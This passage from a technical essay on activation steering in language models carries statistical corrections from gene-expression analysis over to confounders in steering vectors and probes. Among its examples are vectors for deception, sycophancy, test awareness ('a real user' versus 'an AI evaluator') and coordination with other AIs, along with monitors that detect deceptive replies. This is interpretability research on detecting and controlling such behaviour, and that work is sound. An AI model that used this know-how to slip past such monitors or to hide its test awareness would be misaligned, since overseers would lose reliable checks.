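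The researcher now runs the network on the input 1, but replaces the component along (1, 1, 0) with the component from the input 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. This happens because the difference in the ignored value has activated the second value, which the network never otherwise uses. The result makes it look, wrongly, as if the researcher has found where the network stores its input.

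Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must choose between two names. Swapping one optimised direction inside a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but swapping the layer's entire activation slightly increased it. A mean difference is less prone to this error than an optimised direction, because a value with the same average in both classes adds nothing to it. In the earlier small network, the mean difference would point along (1, 0, 1).

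Steering can also push a model outside its normal range just by being too strong. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave two models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, either correct or with the answers shuffled among the examples. Qwen 2.5 7B put verbs in the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B translated English into Spanish. They steered the models with function vectors, which they built from the average outputs of a few attention heads on correct prompts.

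The table shows how far each intervention restored the right answer on shuffled prompts. 100% is the effect of inserting the correct prompt's activations at the final token in every remaining layer.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its chosen strength | 54% | 82% |
| Same vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
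| Another task's vector, same length as in the first row | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same length as in the first row | 18% | −32% |

At the chosen strengths, the vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, they had almost no effect, and the model's own activation also had almost none. The successful vectors therefore didn't work by recreating the state that the model reaches at that token and layer. In Qwen, a vector for another task worked at least as well. But Shih and colleagues tested only one task per model, which they chose because steering worked well on it. The model may also hold the relevant information at other tokens or layers.

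Different vectors can also have the same effect. If the later layers don't respond to a direction $u$, then $v + u$ steers exactly as $v$ does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors in two models and found little change in traits such as politeness. In one comparison, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects on sentiment, but probably because neither did much, so this is weaker evidence than the argument about $u$.

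### Which tests support a stronger claim?

The tests below run roughly from the weakest evidence about mechanism to the strongest.

| Test | Explanation that it can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of this size would have the effect | The vector disturbs the model more than random directions do |
| Directions with matched side effects | The effect comes from a general disturbance | The vector carries a label or another confounder |
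| Cases where the concept and the label disagree | The vector pushes toward a fixed answer | It follows a confounder that the cases don't vary |
| Removal as well as addition | The model doesn't need the direction for the behaviour | The direction serves some broader purpose |
| Tracing the later computation | The effect bypasses the proposed mechanism | The mechanism differs in other tasks or models |

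Random directions are an easy comparison to beat. In Qwen3 14B, their cosines with the real vector had a standard deviation of only 0.014, so they were almost perpendicular to it. Vectors of equal length may also disturb the model by different amounts, so Luo and colleagues matched the directions by their side effects on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

When side effects were matched, steering against sycophancy with the mean difference had a larger effect than steering with any of 320 random directions or any of 320 directions drawn from the eight main axes of variation. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the mean difference, so the result missed the study's strict threshold for significance. But all four had cosines above 0.8 with the mean difference, so they are weak evidence against it.

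Mean differences also substantially outperformed random directions, shuffled vectors and directions with matched side effects across the four models and seven behaviours in *How Far Can You Steer?*, so their effects evidently depend on the direction. These controls can't detect a label push, though, because a vector toward one label will also outperform random directions.

Detecting a label push requires cases where the label and the concept disagree. Cross-rule transfer and reassigning the labels can both provide them. Shih and colleagues told models which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer, then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned meanings on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The effect of steering didn't switch with the labels, so the vectors weren't supplying a general signal for "correct answer".

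Removing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it, but a single removal that has little effect is only weak evidence that it doesn't. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the sign direction from one layer at a time, the lead hardly changed except at Llama's last contributing layers. Removing five layers' contributions together cut Llama's lead by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integration by parts, more than for any of 40 random sets of five layers. A removal that stops the behaviour can also mislead, because the direction may be necessary for many tasks, so researchers should check unrelated tasks as well.

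Shih and colleagues also give an example of tracing in which an edit built from mean differences passes. They trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One part of the state has two possible values and depends on the order of the moves. They changed this value in the activation using the difference between the class means for the two values, and left the written text unchanged.

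Suppose the value is the position of a switch, an edit sets it to "on", and the next move flips it. A model that uses the edited value should answer "off", but a vector that only pushes toward the answer "on" would make it answer "on". The models applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match. In the first version, disabling one attention connection from the edited token removed 94% of the effect. In the second, a route of four connections accounted for about 69%.

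This test needs an exact rule for what should happen after the edit, and honesty has no such rule. Researchers can still use partial versions of the test. For example, if a vector is supposed to change what a model believes about a fact, it should also change the conclusions the model draws from that fact.

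## Which corrections from gene expression analysis carry over?

The corrections that change how researchers collect their data carry over best, because researchers can write whatever prompts they need. If every deceptive prompt turns out to be long, they can write some short ones, whereas a biologist usually can't start again after discovering that one laboratory processed all the diseased tissue. Statistical adjustments are less reliable because they need a record of the unwanted property or separate data that reveal it, and they fail when the property coincides completely with the concept. Methods that rely on gene expression data being counts need changes before they make sense for activations.

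### What matched pairs cancel and what they leave in

Crossing the concept with format or length deals with confounders that the researcher can name, and using several independent framings shows how much the wording matters. Matched pairs can also remove influences that nobody has thought of. Suppose the two prompts in pair $i$ share a situation that contributes $m_i$ to both activations, and the instruction in the positive prompt adds the concept $c$ and something else, $r$. The difference is

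$$(m_i + c + r) - m_i = c + r .$$

The situation's effect cancels, even if the researcher didn't record its topic, length or difficulty. But $r$ is the same in every pair, so adding more pairs doesn't reduce it.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If situations shift a coordinate with a standard deviation of 3 and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.14, compared with 0.45 for 100 different situations in each class.

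Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, measured how much $r$ can matter. They gave three models the same moral dilemmas under a neutral instruction and under an instruction to apply Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows. They built a second vector in the same way for utilitarian ethics, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. Each instruction requests an ethical framework and also specifies which one. The two vectors can be written as

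$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d ,$$

where $s$ is the part they share. Only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length belonged to $d$, which for vectors of equal length means a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90.

On new dilemmas, asking a model for one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, but the two vectors had nearly the same effect on each score. At the higher strength in the main experiment, between a twentieth and a third of the matched vector pairs produced identical responses. As with the vector that pushed answers toward one label, a comparison with random vectors could not have revealed this.

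Subtracting one vector from the other cancels the shared part, $s$. Without rescaling, the resulting direction separated the frameworks only about a tenth as well as prompting did, no better than a random direction. Scaling it up achieved a quarter to two fifths of prompting's effect before the quality of the responses fell too far. Removing the shared part made the vector more specific, but its effect was not very strong. Subtraction worked better for optimistic and pessimistic tones, whose vectors share less. A language model assigned the scores. Scores from a second judge led to the same conclusions but agreed only weakly with the first judge's Kantian scores.

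This suggests an improvement to the pairs that contrasted "a real user" with "an AI evaluator". A researcher could add a third framing, such as an AI customer, and subtract its average activation from the evaluator's. That would cancel the part of the activation that comes from talking to an AI.

### Adjusting for properties that the researcher recorded

When the data already exist, the simplest adjustment is to add the unwanted property to a regression. For input $i$, let $x_i$ be 1 in class A and 0 in class B, and let $z_i$ be a recorded property such as length. The model is

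$$h_i = a + b\,x_i + g\,z_i + \text{noise} ,$$

where $b$ is the adjusted mean difference. Suppose deceptive replies average 120 tokens and honest ones 80, and a projection rises by 0.05 per token within each class. If the raw difference is 3, length accounts for 0.05 × 40 = 2 of it, and the adjusted difference is 1.

This method carries over almost unchanged. Linear regression suits activations better than RNA counts because activations are continuous. The researcher still has to choose the right form for the effect of length, and should not adjust for length if deception itself affects it.

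ComBat is a more elaborate method for samples from several batches. Johnson, Rabinovic and Li published it in 2007. According to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, earlier methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch, while most studies had far fewer. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, write the model for gene $g$ in sample $j$ of batch $i$ as

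$$Y_{ijg} = \alpha_g + X_{ij}\beta_g + \gamma_{ig} + \delta_{ig}\,\varepsilon_{ijg} .$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is the gene's overall level, $X_{ij}\beta_g$ is the effect of the sample's condition, $\gamma_{ig}$ is the shift due to the batch, and $\delta_{ig}$ is the batch's effect on the spread. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract each gene's overall level and the effect of the condition, then divide by the gene's typical spread.
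2. Estimate each batch's shift and spread for every gene.
3. Shrink these estimates toward their average over all genes in the batch.
4. Remove the batch effects and restore the overall level and the effect of the condition.

For activations, a batch could be a source dataset, a prompt template or the model that rewrote the prompts. The third step assumes that a batch's effects on different genes come from a common distribution. This assumption is harder to justify for coordinates that an engineer could rotate, and it matters less when a researcher can collect hundreds of prompts from each source. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version of ComBat that adjusts only the averages, and another that leaves one reference batch unchanged. The reference version would suit a probe already in use, because adding a new batch with ordinary ComBat changes the adjusted training data, and the developer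 might then have to rebuild the probe.

### False confidence after cleaning

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, show that removing batch effects and then analysing the data as if there had been no batches can exaggerate the evidence for group differences. For example, two groups might have 60 samples each, with 10 from group A and 50 from group B in the first batch and the reverse in the second. By their formula, the comparisons within batches are as informative as a balanced study with 33 samples per group, but analysing the corrected data this way assumes 60.

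The test statistic is then about 1.34 times too large, and a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 14% of the time. The inflation depends on how unbalanced the batches are, so it would be the same with 1,200 samples.

Nygaard and colleagues also reanalysed a comparison between a multiple sclerosis drug and a generic version. After they cleaned the data with ComBat, 2,011 genes appeared to differ, but only 11 did when they included the batch in the statistical model instead. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* (2021) calls this second approach one-step correction, because the same model handles both the batches and the comparison.

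Subtracting each batch's average without accounting for the groups causes the opposite problem. If group A is truly 6 higher in the example above and the batches have no effect, the batch averages are 1 and 5. Subtracting them shrinks the difference between the groups from 6 to 3.3.

Activation researchers should therefore estimate the effects of source and concept together. They also need to keep test data out of the correction. ComBat uses the class labels to preserve the effect of the condition, so correcting all the activations before setting aside a test set would let the test labels influence the test data.

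### Estimating factors that nobody recorded

Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, addressed hidden factors. In a study of disease, for example, patients' ages might affect hundreds of genes even if nobody recorded them. Surrogate variable analysis tries to recover such a factor from the pattern it leaves across genes:

1. Remove the effect of disease from every gene and look for strong patterns in what remains.
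2. Find the genes that follow each pattern.
3. Use those genes' original measurements to build a surrogate variable, which stands in for the hidden factor.
4. Add the surrogate variables to the regression as if someone had measured them.

The third step returns to the original measurements because the first step removed everything that differs on average between diseased and healthy samples. If the diseased patients are older, the first step also removed part of the effect of age. Leek and Storey simulated 1,000 studies with one hidden factor, and the surrogate variable's correlation with that factor averaged 0.95.

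The general idea could work for activations, since a property such as formality probably affects many coordinates. The second step is less suitable because it identifies a subset of genes that a factor affects, and almost every coordinate of an activation may respond to almost every property. Learned features are a more natural choice than coordinates.

The researcher may also want to keep the pattern. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* (2020) warns that surrogate variable analysis can remove unknown but important biological differences. In a collection of deceptive replies, the strongest remaining pattern could be the difference between evasion and outright lies, which a monitor might need.

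### Negative controls and emotion vectors

Negative controls offer a way to tell unwanted variation from the signal. Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2012), in *Using control genes to correct for unwanted variation in microarray data*, used genes that biologists know in advance are unaffected by the factor of interest. Any variation they share must then come from something else. Their method, RUV-2 (from "remove unwanted variation"), assumes that the table of measurements $Y$ follows

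$$Y = X\beta + W\alpha + \varepsilon ,$$

where $X$ is the factor of interest and $W$ contains the unwanted factors. For control genes, $\beta$ is zero. The first step is to estimate $W$ from the main patterns in those genes, and the second is to regress every gene on $X$ and the estimated $W$ together. In studies of sex differences in the brain, it performed as well as ComBat and surrogate variable analysis, or better.

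*Correcting gene expression data* (2012), a later paper by the same group, describes naive RUV-2, a simpler version that leaves $X$ out and subtracts everything the estimated $W$ can explain. This works well only if the unwanted factors are not too correlated with the factor of interest.

Anthropic used a similar step for the emotion vectors it published in April 2026. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. After computing a vector for each of the 171 emotions, they projected out the main axes of variation in activations on neutral transcripts, using enough axes to explain 50% of the variance.

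The comparison with RUV is only an analogy. RUV-2 uses control genes from the same samples as the other genes, so it can estimate how strongly an unwanted factor affected each sample. Sofroniew and colleagues used separate neutral transcripts as controls and projected out the directions in which those transcripts varied, regardless of how much the emotional stories varied along them. Both methods need controls that contain the unwanted variation but not the concept. For example, if the stories about fear often take place at night but the neutral transcripts never mention night, projecting out the transcripts' directions won't remove that confounder.

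Sofroniew and colleagues report that the projection reduced some fluctuations from token to token, but that their qualitative findings also held with the raw vectors. The findings therefore don't depend on the correction, which also means they provide little evidence that it removed important confounders. The researchers think some confounders probably remain.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories and 500 neutral dialogues. The projection removed 18% of the variance in the raw vectors. The main axis of the cleaned vectors correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant 45 emotions are, compared with 0.81 in Claude. However, at least 52% of the vectors activated most strongly on a token that expresses no concept by itself. This could be a remaining confounder,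 though Hollowell cites earlier work in which models summarised sentiment at punctuation and names, so some of these peaks may be meaningful.

Sofroniew and colleagues also checked the vectors by steering. Claude chose between activities, two at a time, from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into chess-style Elo scores. They then added emotion vectors, at half the typical length of an activation, while Claude read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's activation had predicted preferences before steering.

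This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's stated preferences, but weaker evidence that each vector isolates its own emotion, because a shared component for pleasantness could produce much of the correlation.

Replicates are another source of controls. If biologists measure the same sample in two laboratories, any difference between the measurements is unwanted. Paraphrases of a text could serve as replicates for activations, and they are very easy to produce.

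### Contrastive Covariance Steering

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) estimates unwanted variation from other concepts instead of neutral text. Its method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, works as follows for a target concept $t$:

1. Average the activations for each concept, then average these means to get a common centre $\mu_G$. The target's displacement from the centre is $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$.
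2. For each concept $c$, compute its scatter about the common centre, $S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^T$, where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance within that class.
3. Subtract the average scatter of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight $r$, from the target's scatter: $A_t = S_t - r\,\bar S_{\text{other}}$.
4. Find the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$, which are the directions where the target's scatter most exceeds the weighted scatter of the others.
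5. Project $\delta_t$ onto these directions and use the result as the steering vector.

For example, let the first coordinate be +3 or −3 depending on topic, and let the second contain the concept plus noise with a variance of 1. Many other classes divide evenly between the topics, so the common centre is close to zero, but 90% of the target class has the first topic. If the concept adds 1, the target's displacement is (2.4, 1), which has a cosine of 0.92 with the topic direction. With $r = 3$,

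$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 2.4 \\ 2.4 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - 3\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -18 & 2.4 \\ 2.4 & -1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Its leading eigenvector is about (0.14, 0.99), so projecting onto it reduces the cosine with topic to 0.14. With $r = 1$, the cosine would fall only to 0.63.

In the experiment with skewed topics, the method reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071 and raised the steering score from 0.306 to 0.543. The new score is close to the 0.583 the researchers reached with topic labels, which this method doesn't need.

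It also improved steering on ordinary data. On AxBench, which scores steering from 0 to 2, it scored 75% to 151% higher than the plain mean difference in three models. In Gemma 2 9B, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.84, still below the 1.03 from asking the model for the concept. Part of the gain came from tuning $k$ and $r$ for each concept, since fixed values gave 0.70 in the same model, but the competing methods were tuned as well. Five to ten other concepts were enough for most of the benefit.

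The method works only if the unwanted property varies within the other classes. If every target example had one topic and every other example had the opposite one, the other classes would barely vary along the topic coordinate, so the method would keep that coordinate.

### Removing too much

A correction can remove part of the concept along with the confounder. Suppose the true concept vector is (3, 4) and a researcher projects out (1, 0) because activations on neutral text vary in that direction. This leaves (0, 4) and removes 36% of the vector's squared length. If a later layer depends only on the first coordinate, adding the corrected vector will have no effect on that layer.

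This could easily happen with emotion vectors. Neutral transcripts may vary in formality or urgency, and the model may also use those directions to represent calm or panic. We can't tell from Hollowell's figure of 18% whether the projection removed confounders, real emotional content or both. For comparison, projecting out 50 random directions from a 4,608-dimensional space removes only about 1% of a vector's squared length on average.

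*Correcting gene expression data* gives a corresponding example from biology, in which one batch contains most of one cancer subtype and a second batch contains most of another. Projecting out the batch effect then removes much of the difference between the subtypes. The paper recommends shrinking each unwanted pattern according to how much the controls vary along it, instead of removing it completely. Activation researchers can also compare detection and steering before and after a projection, as long as they use data in which the confounder no longer predicts the class.

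### Why perfect confounding defeats every adjustment

When format coincided completely with being tested, the data determined only the sum of the two effects. Likewise, if $z_i = x_i$ for every input, the regression can estimate $b + g$ but not $b$ or $g$ separately. ComBat has the same problem because it estimates the same two effects. Surrogate variable analysis may miss the confounder or produce a copy of the class label. Projecting out the whole difference between the batches also removes the concept.

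In *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies*, Peixoto, Risso and colleagues (2015) warn that RUV will not be effective if, for example, a laboratory prepares all its genetically altered mice on one day and all its normal mice on another.

New data can help separate the effect of format from the effect of context. Suppose the mean activation difference between multiple-choice tests and ordinary chats is (2, 6), and the mean difference between neutral prompts in the same two formats is (0, 5). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2, 1), which is the effect of context if format has the same effect everywhere. Projecting out the format direction would leave (2, 0), which loses the part of the context effect that lies along that direction.

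The vector that made Llama answer "contradiction" had the same problem, since every success had one label and every failure had the other. Yuan and Vlachos point out that this happens in any two-label task where the model's failures fall mostly on one label. A researcher would need successes and failures with both labels, which might require different prompts or a different model.

### What needs to change

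Analyses of activations should use ordinary linear models or shuffled labels instead of the variance formulas for RNA counts. Count models may still be useful for the number of tokens on which a sparse feature is active, if the analysis treats tokens from the same text as related.

Library-size normalisation corrects for differences in sequencing depth, the total number of reads per sample. If one sample has twice as many reads as another, a gene with twice as many reads in that sample may be no more active. An activation vector has no corresponding total. Dividing it by its norm can discard a real difference between the classes, and one extreme coordinate can determine the result. For counts of active features, the number of tokens in the text corresponds to sequencing depth. Peixoto and colleagues found that even in biology, this kind of normalisation doesn't remove batch effects.

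False discovery control also depends on what the researcher tests. The standard procedure sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q ,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share of false discoveries. It then reports the first $k$ results. With 10,000 tests and $q = 0.05$, reporting 200 results requires the 200th p-value to be at most 0.001. At that threshold, chance alone would produce about ten results, or 5% of the list.

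The procedure gives arbitrary results for raw coordinates because the results depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the mean difference is (5, 0, 0, 0) and each coordinate has an independent standard error of 1.5. The first coordinate has a p-value of about 0.001, so the procedure yields one discovery. A rotation can turn the same vector into (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), where each coordinate has a p-value of about 0.10 and the procedure yields no discoveries. A test based on the vector's length would give the same result in both cases.

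Learned features are different because people interpret each one separately. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) selects between 1,000 and 10,000 of the 131,072 features in a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, using only the size of their average differences, and computes a cleaner steering vector from them. At the best of four settings, the success rate rose from 38% to 46% for steering toward coordination with other AIs and fell from 34% to 32% for steering toward refusal. Each result used only 50 prompts, so these changes amount to four prompts and one prompt.

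If the p-values come from independent texts or framings, false discovery control would show which of the selected features differ reliably between the classes, but not which are useful for steering.

| Error | Remedy | Does it carry over? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroups cancel or dilute a difference | Examine individual differences and build separate directions | Yes | The researcher names the subgroups in advance |
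| Classes contain different mixes of subgroups | Compare within subgroups, using the same weights | Yes | Every subgroup contains both classes |
| Format or source coincides with the concept | Crossed design or random assignment | Yes, more easily than in biology | The researcher can write new prompts |
| Situations differ between classes | Matched pairs | Yes | The change within a pair adds little besides the concept |
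| An instruction adds more than the concept | Subtract the vector for a competing instruction | Not a genomics method, but easy to apply | The competing instruction shares the unwanted part |
| A recorded property differs between classes | Regression with covariates | Yes | The classes overlap, and the property is not a consequence of the concept |
| Data come from several sources | ComBat | Partly | Both classes appear within sources, and the analysis includes uncertainty from the correction |
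| Hidden factors affect the activations | Surrogate variable analysis | Partly | The factors are neither part of the concept nor a copy of the label |
| Unwanted variation also appears in controls | RUV or projection using neutral text | By analogy | The controls contain the confounder but not the concept |
| Many items share a few framings | Average within framings (pseudobulk) | Yes | Each class has several independent framings |
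| Rare features have extreme ratios | Shrinkage | Yes, for sparse features | Standard errors account for related tokens |
| Samples differ in sequencing depth | Library-size normalisation | Only for feature counts | Text length takes the place of depth |
| Many tests produce false alarms | False discovery control | Yes, for learned features | The p-values come from independent texts or framings |
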